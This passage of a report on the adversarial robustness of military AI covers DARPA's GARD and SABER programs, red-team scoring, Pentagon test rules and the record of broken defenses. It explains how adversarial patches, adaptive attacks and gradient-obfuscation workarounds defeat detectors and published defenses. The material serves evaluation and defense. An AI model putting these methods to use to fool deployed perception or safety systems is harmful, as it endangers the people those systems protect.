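Making individual models more robust can also make them less diverse. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) lowered each model's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Each model became harder to fool, but the models also became more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often. The paper proposes a training method to reduce this side effect.

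### Changing the model in the field

A moving-target defense replaces or varies the model so that an enemy's knowledge of it goes out of date. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses a pool of models that the operator updates periodically. *MorphStrata* (2026) creates variants of a forecasting model by altering randomly chosen blocks of the network. Its defense tended to work better when the variants were farther apart.

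For cameras, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) set out a full scheme in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*:

1. Copy the factory model several times and randomly alter the weights of each copy.
2. Retrain the copies on the device while its computer is idle.
3. Run the copies on each new image and use the majority's label.
4. If the copies disagree too much, flag the image and, where possible, ask a person.

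Attacks designed on the factory model fooled a new model only 7% to 17% of the time. Retraining altered copies of the factory model was up to four times faster than training from scratch. Running the copies one at a time and stopping once the answer was clear enough cut processing time by up to a factor of five. The tests used digits, tiny photographs and road signs.

The 7% to 17% range is for attacks designed on the factory model alone. The enemy's obvious response, suggested by the Gmail results, is to make many altered copies of the factory model and design one attack against all of them.

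Nasr and colleagues made that harder by using a secret key to scramble each file with one round of a standard cipher before the network reads it. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google deployed this defense in Gmail. The team warns that an attacker with full access could still succeed, and that scrambling might ruin accuracy on harder tasks. A drone's key would also be harder to protect than a mail server's, because the drone carries it over enemy territory. Giving each drone a separate key would limit the damage from a capture, but each key needs its own trained network.

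Another option is to store several models and pick one at random for each frame. This doesn't make the individual models stronger. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), random selection among diverse models defeated a standard attack, but a stronger set of attacks reduced accuracy to slightly below the individual models' average.

Switching models at random may still help against a printed patch, which can't change between frames. If a patch consistently hides a truck from two of a drone's five stored models, a drone that picks a model at random for each frame would miss the truck in ten consecutive frames only about once in 10,000 tries. A drone that always runs one of the two vulnerable models would miss it every time. But switching also gives a decoy more chances to fool at least one model.

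### A fleet with one weakness

Song and colleagues describe using an identical, unchanging model on every device as a single point of failure. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones with the same model, and the enemy captures one and designs a patch that always hides a truck from it. The patch would work on all 1,000. If the army had instead spread ten models evenly across the fleet, the patch would fool the 100 drones with the captured model and some of the other 900. If it fooled 20% of those 900 (a transfer rate of 20%), it would fool 280 drones in total. At a transfer rate of 80%, it would fool 820.

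If the enemy can't test a pattern beforehand, using several models lowers the chance that it fools the whole fleet, but not the average number of drones it fools. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, a pattern with a 30% chance of fooling each model will fool 300 drones on average, whether the fleet uses one model or ten. With one model, there is a 30% chance that it fools every drone, but with ten independent models that chance is about six in a million. This matters most when several drones search the same road, because one that sees the truck can alert the others.

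Putting one model on each drone needs no extra onboard computing, whereas a three-model vote needs roughly three times as much computing as a single model. Storage is less of a problem with small models. The compact detector that Wang and colleagues tested takes 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for YOLOv3.

Testing and certification cost more because developers have to check every model for missed targets and false alarms, and repeat the checks whenever they replace one. If each approved model has a 1% chance of a serious fault that testing missed, the chance that at least one of ten has such a fault is nearly 10%, though the fault would affect only a tenth of the fleet. If a weapon picks its own targets, an inadequately tested model could cause it to attack civilian vehicles.

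Mixing models across a fleet therefore looks like better value than having several models vote on each drone, provided the models really differ. Swapping one YOLO version for another is easy, but both may have been trained on the same public photographs. Separate training pictures would probably help more, but labeled military pictures are scarce. Before paying for ten models, an army could run Bayer and colleagues' test on its own candidates, using patches designed on one model and on several at once, and keep only the models that rarely fail together.

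## What did DARPA's GARD program achieve?

An army needs a standard way to test models and defenses if it wants to compare them. DARPA set out to build one in 2019 as part of Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year program that also paid for theory and new defenses. In DARPA's launch announcement, program manager Hava Siegelmann said that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

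### What DARPA asked for

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race in which researchers had begun to suspect that defenses are much harder to design than attacks. Most existing defenses worked only against particular attacks, and DARPA refused to fund more of that kind. It divided the work into three parts:

- Theory: find out what makes a model vulnerable, and calculate how well a defense can perform against an attacker with given knowledge and resources.
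- Defenses: protect models against broad classes of attack. Every team had to work on still images and on audio, video or both.
- Evaluation: build a testbed with realistic scenarios. The organization that built it could not also hold a contract for theory or defenses, so it would not be grading its own work.

GARD's first phase covered single sensors, the second covered several sensors of one type, and the third covered combinations such as video with sound. Bruce Draper, who managed the program, described it in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems*. About 15 organizations took part in the program. Universities developed most of the algorithms, while IBM, MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies did much of the work on testing.

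Draper knew of no larger project of this kind. Institutes with military ties in other countries have published on the same problem, including Fraunhofer IOSB in Germany and the Chinese Academy of Military Science. But each of their papers reports a method or a test, which offers little to compare with GARD's program-wide targets.

DARPA set the targets with two scores, the defense figure of merit (DFOM) and the defense improvement over baseline defense (DIBD):

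$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defense. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense, and B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as adversarial training. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, adversarial training raises it to 34%, and a new defense raises it to 70%. The new defense recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.75. Adversarial training recovers only 24 points, so the new defense's DIBD is 60/24, or 2.5.

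For images, the targets rose from 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase to 0.95 and 3 in the last. The second score, DIBD, can be high only if the old defense is weak. If adversarial training recovers half the lost accuracy, a perfect defense scores only 2. For audio and video, the final DIBD target was 100, which is possible only if the old defense recovers no more than about 1% of the lost accuracy.

DARPA also limited the program to published attacks and told the teams not to develop new ones. This made the tests easier to repeat, but published attacks may not include the adaptive attack that would beat a new defense. GARD also excluded military systems and data because it was basic research.

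### Four products

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that GARD's researchers had released four resources to the public.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library for developers. IBM started it in 2018, before GARD, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*. A developer wraps a model in ART's standard interface and chooses an attack, and the library generates attacked inputs to test the model. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defenses. ART's documentation lists defenses ranging from adversarial training to JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink photo files, but listing a defense doesn't mean recommending it.

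Armory is for testers, who may have bought a finished model. The tester writes a configuration file that names the model, data, attack and defense. Armory then runs the test in a container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same way on different computers, and saves the results. All attacks and defenses use ART's interface, so the tester can swap one attack or defense for another without changing the rest of the test.

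APRICOT is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural surroundings. The patches are meant to make a detector report one of ten kinds of everyday object. A developer can use the photographs to test a patch filter without printing anything, but can't adapt the patches to the filter. A later set, Dynamic APRICOT, makes this possible with photographs of green boards, taken at three distances, three heights and three angles in each of 15 scenes. Software can insert any pattern into the green area and adjust it to the recorded lighting.

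Google contributed a self-study course with "test dummies", models whose defenses Google already knew to be broken. Each represents a common idea for a defense, and students must find out why it fails. DARPA included the course because developers often believed a defense would work against many attacks, then found that a slight variation defeated it.

### One evaluation, from scenario to score

Armory's *Scenarios* gives the task, data, threat model and measures for each standard test. One of them resembles the work of a reconnaissance drone, which has to find objects in a city from above. The test goes through these steps:

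1. Load 20 overhead pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator. Each has a green area that marks where the attacker may put a patch.
2. Run the detector on the clean pictures.
3. Compute a patch over 1,000 rounds of adjustment, insert it with realistic lighting, and run the detector again.
4. Repeat the test with a defense. The standard one for comparison is JPEG compression, which may remove some of the fine detail a patch relies on.
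5. Record average precision, the share of real objects found, and the number of false objects per picture.

The test has one version with a camera alone and another that adds a depth sensor. In the second version the attacker can also alter the depth readings, by up to 3 meters. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives these results:

| Detector | Average precision, clean | Average precision, attacked | Real objects found, attacked | False objects per picture, attacked |
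|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, no defense | 0.65 | 0.05 | 19% | 56.1 |
| Camera and depth, no defense | 0.66 | 0.14 | 41% | 29.5 |
| Camera and depth, JPEG compression | 0.70 | 0.16 | 47% | 25.7 |

JPEG compression recovered 0.02 of the 0.52 in average precision lost to the attack, for a DFOM of about 0.04. To reach GARD's final DFOM target of 0.95, a defense would have needed to keep average precision at about 0.63. JPEG compression was only a baseline for comparison, so its score doesn't measure how well the program's own defenses worked.

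The false detections in the last column matter as much as average precision. The camera-only detector produced about three per picture without an attack and 56 with the patch. An analyst would see at once that something was wrong, even if the real vehicles were hard to pick out. A patch that hid the same vehicles without creating false detections would be more dangerous.

Armory has no score for the camera-only detector with JPEG compression under this patch, because its JPEG software doesn't supply the gradients that the attack needs. This is the result a buyer would most want. With a weaker patch that did work with that software, average precision was 0.43 with no defense and 0.40 with JPEG compression, so the defense made detection slightly worse.

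Armory also ran the two-sensor attack on a separate set of 15 pictures and let the attacker change the depth readings by no more than 3 cm. Average precision still fell from 0.58 to 0.19. This agrees with the earlier finding that an enemy can defeat a fused system mainly through its camera, though the test used only 15 simulated pictures.

### A defense that failed twice

The GARD-funded defense with the clearest record under attack is the "honeypot", developed by a University of Chicago team. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), the team deliberately trained weak spots into a network. An attacker's search tends to find these first. Images that exploit them leave a recognizable trace in the network's internal signals, so the software can flag those images. The method caught nearly all standard attacks.

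Before the final version of the honeypot defense paper came out, Nicholas Carlini of Google offered to test the defense. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that breaking it took two and a half hours. The defense caught none of the attacks, even with its threshold set to flag 10% of clean images. The Chicago team included Carlini's attacks in its paper, conceded that they broke the basic version, and proposed a repair that checks a random selection of the internal signals. In a test on handwritten digits, the repair cut the attacks' success rate to about 40%.

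The repair also failed. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked the honeypot on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The Chicago team had reported a 2% success rate for attacks of the same size, but the new attack succeeded 100% of the time with the detector's false alarm rate at 5%. The same technique defeated three other published detectors.

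Although one failure doesn't prove that every defense GARD funded is flawed, it shows that a good result against published attacks can mean little. That was the weakness in the program's own rules. The Chicago team drew a similar lesson and called for defense papers to include tougher attacks designed to beat the specific defense.

DARPA also helped fund research on attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). A DARPA contract supported the work, although the acknowledgments don't name GARD. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) presented further attacks as the program was ending, and its acknowledgments give GARD's solicitation number.

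### Handover to the Pentagon

In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA announced that the agency had passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

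The handover had begun earlier. In 2023, Two Six Technologies copied Armory for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO program that develops test software for the whole department, according to the company's *Armory open-source strategy*. The copy soon diverged from the original and became a separate product, armory-library. By February 2024, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) listed both ART and Armory among the office's testing tools.

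The original Armory is now out of use. Its developers tell anyone outside GARD to use armory-library instead, and Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a page that tracks open-source projects, shows no changes to the code for a year. As of September 2025, the successor's code had last changed in July. It had drawn less public interest than the original, with 18 users bookmarking it on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 183. However, bookmarks are a poor guide to use inside the Pentagon, where most of the intended users work.

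ART is much more popular, with about 6,000 bookmarks. The Linux Foundation counts contributors from 126 organizations, but only three active maintainers can approve changes, and the median response time is 30 days. Cankurt dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025, and Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed it as the newest release in June 2026.

That version also has a security flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, a maliciously altered model file can run an attacker's code when one of ART's components loads it. The flaw affects only testers who use that component, but testers often load models that someone else built.

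IBM has made a smaller version of ART, called HEART, for defense testers. IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* describes a selection of attacks and measures, with guides and a graphical interface for people who write little code. HEART works with JATIC's other tools. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also directs testers to GARD's resources.

The tools are available and Pentagon offices recommend them, but this evidence doesn't show how many weapons programs have used them. A later DARPA program, SABER, is responsible for testing fielded systems.

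### Outcome and aim

GARD came closest to its aim in its work on evaluation. A tester can now run a standard patch attack without writing the code for it, and can repeat another team's test with the same data and settings, neither of which was easy in 2019.

GARD made less progress on theory. Draper said in 2023 that practice was ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go". He compared the field with encryption, where the length of a key indicates how hard a code is to break. Nobody can yet give a similar figure for how hard an object detector is to fool. The certified defenses described earlier come closest, but their guarantees cover only patches up to a stated size.

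Turek called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art" in 2024, but DefenseScoop's account gives no scores to compare with the program's targets. Draper, another program official, had been more modest and did not expect any one defense to be "perfect forever". The research record supports Draper. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the range of attacks that matter for deployed systems that handle several kinds of input.

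Draper proposed something like antivirus updates rather than a perfect defense. When a new attack appears, researchers around the world work on a defense, and everyone who uses ART can install it quickly. This is more realistic than building a model that nobody can deceive, but it needs steady upkeep after the funding ends. Eleven months without a new release of ART is a long time, because Russian crews can repaint a truck in an afternoon.

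## How do armed forces red-team their own AI?

GARD's software lets a tester attack a detector on a computer, with access to the model's weights and every pixel of the image. An enemy first has to find out what software a vehicle runs, then get a pattern or a false signal in front of its sensors before the vehicle drives past. An army can learn how hard that is by forming a red team to attack its own equipment as an enemy would. In 2025 DARPA said that nobody was yet doing this for military AI in realistic conditions. Its SABER program is meant to build the first such team.

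### From the laboratory to the field

Laboratory robustness tests usually examine one model on its own, as did most of the tests of patches and filters described earlier.

Developmental and operational tests examine a whole system that the military intends to use. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, explains that developmental testing checks whether a system can meet its design requirements, while operational testing checks whether it meets its operational intent. For example, a drone might find 90% of parked trucks from 100 meters up on a test range, as its contract requires. An operational test should show if the same drone would be of little use in a war, where trucks sit under trees and a tired operator has seconds to look at each alert.

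Operational red teaming adds an opponent who can choose which part of the system to attack. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, complains that people focus too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

### Did AI red teaming really not exist?

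In slides for possible contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) wrote that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". He compared this with cybersecurity, which the Pentagon tests in six steps. Testers work out the security requirements, map the ways an attacker could get in, and look for weaknesses with the developers' cooperation. They then attack the system during development, examine it again with cooperation, and finally attack it as an enemy would. For AI, Bastian listed only rough versions of the first three steps. He added that the Pentagon had no suitable tools or procedures for AI red teams, no test ground for them and no rules for certifying them.

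DARPA's call for proposals for the program, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), says more cautiously that there is "no well-developed capability" of this kind. That wording is easier to defend because Hartnett and colleagues had already field-tested attacks in the desert, although their test involved no military system or operator.

The Pentagon had also already required testing against such attacks. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since December 9, 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI. Under the manual, realistic tests of whether a system can survive and destroy its targets must include "counter-AI techniques", among them evasion, which includes patches and camouflage. Three months after it took effect, Bastian was telling contractors that nobody had the tools to run such tests.

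### How SABER works

The call for proposals divides the participants into three teams:

- Contractors develop attack techniques, and one of them combines these into a single toolkit.
- Developers of existing vehicles and drones, the "blue" side, provide the systems to attack.
- A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the effects.

The red team, made up of the contractors and the government team, can use four kinds of attack. Physical attacks change what the sensors detect, for example with printed patterns. Adversarial AI attacks use inputs computed to mislead a model. Cyberattacks come in through the computers, and electronic warfare interferes with sensors or signals. According to Bastian's slides, no earlier work had combined all four.

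The rules allow an attack only if it acts on the AI. The red team may break into a vehicle's computer to change what the model receives, but it may not take over the steering. Without this rule, the exercise could turn into an ordinary hacking test, and a vehicle with excellent vision software might fail because of a weak password.

The red team gets no passwords, model weights or hidden ways in beforehand. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers bidders' questions, says that the exercises will try several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. That comparison could be one of the program's most useful results, because the more full knowledge helps the red team, the more urgently an army needs to protect the models on board drones that could land intact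 in enemy hands.

There are two exercises, each lasting nine months:

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain | Drone with rotors that flies missions on its own |
| Likely sensors | Visible and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Visible and thermal cameras |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed on the way to a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed |

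Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and tries the contractors' new tools in the other three.

Speed and mission success are better measures for a commander than a detector's average precision. A patch might ruin the camera's picture without slowing the vehicle, because the lidar still shows a clear path. A much weaker trick could delay the vehicle by several minutes if it makes it brake for an obstacle that isn't there. DARPA also told bidders it would take a human supervisor's decisions into account, so an alert operator who overrules the software should count in the blue side's favor.

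One bidder's question identified the ground system as RACER, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. RACER is DARPA's software for driving off-road without GPS or a planned route. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that engineers can retrain it for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. If the blue side retrains between experiments, an attack that worked in month three may fail in month six. Real enemies face the same problem, and the Russian crews who switched from stripes to swirls may have run into it.

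### A score that rewards cheap attacks

DARPA rates the red team with one number:

$$R = \frac{1}{aP + bT + cC}$$

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in that exercise. A higher R means a more effective red team. The targets are for R to exceed its baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

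Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the baseline attack slows a vehicle from 10 to 8 meters per second. P is then 0.8. If T and C are 0.5 each, R = 1/(0.4 + 0.125 + 0.125), or 1.54. The final target is 2.15, and a red team can reach it in very different ways:

| Attack | P | T + C | R | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.54 | |
| More damage, same time and cost | 0.43 | 1.00 | 2.15 | +40% |
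| Same damage, less time and cost | 0.80 | 0.26 | 2.15 | +40% |
| Half the damage, almost no time or cost | 0.90 | 0.06 | 2.15 | +40% |
| No attack at all | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | +30% |

A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Rewarding cheap attacks makes sense because an enemy can repeat them along every road. But with these weights, a red team that did nothing would beat the month-six target, as the last row shows. The solicitation leaves the weights open, and giving more weight to damage would solve this problem. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the baseline attack scores 1.35 and doing nothing scores 1.25.

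Bastian's slides call 1/R a proxy for security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so a low figure would mean a high risk. For the drone, the slides calculate P by dividing the mission failure rate by the normal success rate. Taken literally, this means a perfect attack would raise P and lower the red team's score. The solicitation's definition of P avoids this mistake.

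DARPA says it designed the metric to reveal a range of trade-offs instead of a single best attack. Reporting P, T and C separately shows those trade-offs better than combining them into one score. A defender who knows only that R rose by 40% can't tell whether to expect worse attacks or more of them.

### Contracts but no published results

Three contracts are public. BAE Systems won $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BidPulsar (2026), a site that tracks government contracts, lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. Together they total about $12.6 million, a small sum for a program meant to serve as a model for the whole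 department. The program still drew 51 bids, according to HigherGov (2026), another contract tracker.

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in November 2025, but Lockheed Martin's contract began on February 1, 2026. If the program's schedule runs from that date, the ground exercise began around June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the ground vehicle's four experiments should have ended by early December 2026, but DARPA had not published results from any of them by then.

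SABER may never publish much. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. A list of attacks that work on American vehicles would help an enemy. DARPA could still release the share of attacks that failed, or the effect of different levels of access, without describing any techniques. Until it does, SABER provides a test design but no evidence about how vulnerable military AI is.

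### Pentagon rules and the office behind them

Most military AI will never go through a SABER exercise, so its testing depends on the Pentagon's general rules. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires testers not only to attack the system but also to keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. They must test the model as part of the complete system, with its operators, and consider how compressing the model to fit other hardware might change its behavior. Until better test methods exist, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which SABER also leaves out, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

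The Pentagon also published guidance for the earlier, developmental stage of testing in 2025, with a guidebook for AI-enabled systems in February and another for autonomous systems in September. The second, *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), includes adversarial testing among its methods. Testers can use GARD's toolbox for some of this work. But the office responsible for developmental testing admits in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components".

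The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) provides the independent check on operational testing. The office approves any exception to the manual for programs on its oversight list, and DARPA named it as one of the offices that should take over SABER's methods. In May 2025, two months after DARPA launched SABER, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. Its authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

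The cuts reduced the cyber assessment staff from 10 positions to 5, though it later recovered to 9. The land warfare staff fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. The office also lost its emerging technologies directorate. Staff told the auditors that they were overseeing programs outside their expertise and pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, one of SABER's four kinds of attack.

DOT&E oversaw 265 weapons programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of the programs it dropped had finished testing or no longer existed, so the loss of oversight was smaller than those figures suggest. A fast-track route that the services use to field new equipment is a greater worry for AI. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route, and its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests.

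Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. A letter to him from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complains that the Pentagon has never produced an analysis to justify the cuts. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but identified no case where this had happened. The services also have their own operational test agencies, so cutting DOT&E's staff doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests, but it does leave fewer independent people who can ask a service why it omitted the red team.

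### Large exercises and allied forces

Armies also test AI in large field exercises. From July 20 to 29, 2026, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took part in Project Convergence-Capstone 6 in the Mojave Desert. They tested drones, autonomous vehicles, command systems that use AI, and electronic warfare equipment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. There is no clear public evidence that anyone there tried to deceive the AI models.

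An exercise can include an opposing force without testing AI against deception. In November 2025, at an Army training center in the same desert, soldiers playing the enemy sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. In its account, DARPA quotes a sergeant who was pleased with how the vehicles worked, but does not mention any attempt by the troops under observation to fool the sensors, although they had reason to hide.

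Adding a red team to such an exercise would be cheaper than staging a separate event, because the vehicles, terrain and opposing troops are already there. It could also show whether one ally's decoys fool another ally's software. But commanders use these exercises to train thousands of people and try out dozens of devices, and a successful attack on a shared command system in the first hour might disrupt the rest of the week for everyone else. A red team would therefore probably need its own days on the schedule. Space is also limited, and DOT&E has called for more open-air test ranges, partly because of unmanned systems.

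### What a red team can't rule out

A red team needs only one successful attack to prove that a weakness exists, but failed attacks prove much less. If the team tries one attack 30 times and fails every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, by the same arithmetic used earlier for the toy trucks. That limit applies only to that attack in those conditions, not to attacks nobody on the team thought of.

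Even a success can be hard to measure in a week. Suppose a drone completes 18 of 20 missions without an attack and 14 of 20 with one. P is 0.78, which would be a serious loss if the attack caused it, but the difference could be due to chance. If the attack had no effect and the eight failures fell at random among the 40 missions, six or more would be in the attacked group about 12% of the time. More missions would give a clearer result, but each one takes time on the range, and the weather may change in between.

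SABER's plan to compare later experiments with a baseline also can't separate the effect of better tools from the effect of practice. DARPA wants to know whether a red team does better with the new toolkit than without it, but by month nine the team will have watched the same vehicle for eight months. The terrain will get harder too, according to Bastian's slides, though dividing by performance without an attack should correct for some of that. A second team of equal skill, new to the vehicle in month nine and limited to the old tools, would give a fairer comparison. With about $12.6 million in known contracts, DARPA may not be able to afford one.

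Bastian argues that the two systems differ enough in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement for the methods to work on other systems. That is reasonable for the procedures, such as how to plan an attack and record its effects, but less convincing for the findings. If a drone resists every attack in 2027, that is little evidence that a ship-recognition model using radar images would do the same, or even that the same drone would after its next software update.

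### Who fixes what the red team finds?

A red team makes equipment safer only if somebody acts on its findings. When asked whether SABER also covered defense, DARPA replied that it was "not interested in defense". The program does not cover making the blue side's systems more robust, although DARPA promised to share feedback with their developers. The trade report on BAE's contract has "help defend" in its headline, but the work it describes is finding weaknesses.

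Separating attack from repair might make the red team search harder, since it won't have to fix the flaws it finds, and it lets DARPA spend all of a small budget on attacks. But the developers have to find the time and money for repairs themselves, and the solicitation does not require them to make any.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* has a similar gap. It requires the group that plans a program's tests to record the problems those tests reveal, but the stated purpose is to inform future tests. The manual also requires programs to set out what would trigger new tests after a system enters service, and it directs testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. These provisions are useful if a weakness is discovered in the field, but they set no deadline for removing one that the red team has already found.

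Pressure to deliver weapons quickly gives armed forces a reason to leave a weakness unfixed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. That can be a sensible trade in a war, when a drone with a known flaw may be better than no drone, but only if the people using the drone know about the flaw. A commander who knows that a certain kind of decoy fools the drone can at least send a second one to look from another side.

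No public record shows whether any developer has changed a military model because of a SABER finding. Confirming that a weakness is fixed would require the red team to still be in place after the repair, so that it could attack the system again with new methods as well as the old one. Lockheed Martin's contract ends in January 2028, and one of the offices that DARPA expects to continue the work has 45 civilian positions to cover every kind of weapon the Pentagon buys.

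## Why is robustness against an adaptive attacker unsolved?

A red team that looks for a new way to fool a system after a repair is acting as an adaptive attacker. Researchers have tried for more than ten years to build image models that withstand such attackers. Most of their defenses have failed, and the rest protect against only some of the attacks an enemy could try.

Much of the difficulty arises because an army has to choose its model and defenses before a drone takes off, and the enemy can then design a pattern to fool exactly that combination. Suppose the army has two models and the enemy has two patterns, one made to fool each model. Each model finds 20% of the trucks that carry the pattern made for it and 90% of those that carry the other pattern.

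| Who chooses last | Trucks found |
|---|---|
| The enemy, knowing the model | 20% |
| The army, knowing the pattern | 90% |
| Neither knows the other's choice, and both choose at random | 55% |

Researchers usually test a defense against an attacker who knows how it works and moves last, because an army can't tell when the enemy has learned about its defenses. At the front, the side that moves last keeps changing. Ukrainian developers who retrain a detector on photographs of zebra-striped trucks have the last move only until the Russian crews repaint them.

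### A record of broken defenses

An attacker usually designs a pattern by following the gradient of the model's error, and many early defenses seemed to work because they made that gradient useless. Suppose a filter rounds every brightness value to one of ten levels. A slight change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the attacker's search, even though patterns that fool the model still exist.

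In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to resist attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven hid the gradient by using steps like the rounding above, randomness, or computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. When a defense filtered the picture, the researchers ignored the filter in estimating the gradient, because filters are meant to leave the picture almost unchanged. When a defense used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. Under attack, the accuracy of six of the seven defenses fell to between 0% and 9%, while the seventh kept 55%. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues designed it, did not hide the gradient and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

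The paper also lists signs that a test is too weak. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is broken and the defense may not work. Another sign is that an attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access. A buyer can ask for both checks without understanding how the defense works.

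Developers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet most of the thirteen defenses they broke that year had passed such tests. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a poor goal for the attack, so even a perfect search would not have found a picture that fooled the model.

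One of the thirteen defenses hid the gradient on purpose, two years after Athalye and colleagues warned about this. Its network kept only the strongest signals in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image made its output change abruptly. The attacks that broke the thirteen defenses were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and used only well-known tools. Most of the defenses added no robustness. Some developers had also combined their defense with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

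### The same weaknesses in 2025 and 2026

Old attack methods still work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways to protect AI agents that process images of web-shop pages. JPEG compression, GARD's baseline defense, left accuracy at 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. Adding random noise to the images left accuracy at 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are too large to be chance. The attack used a method from 2018, which ignores the filter when estimating the gradient. Armory's testers had no score for one of their JPEG defenses because the software supplied no gradient, and ignoring the filter is the usual way around that problem.

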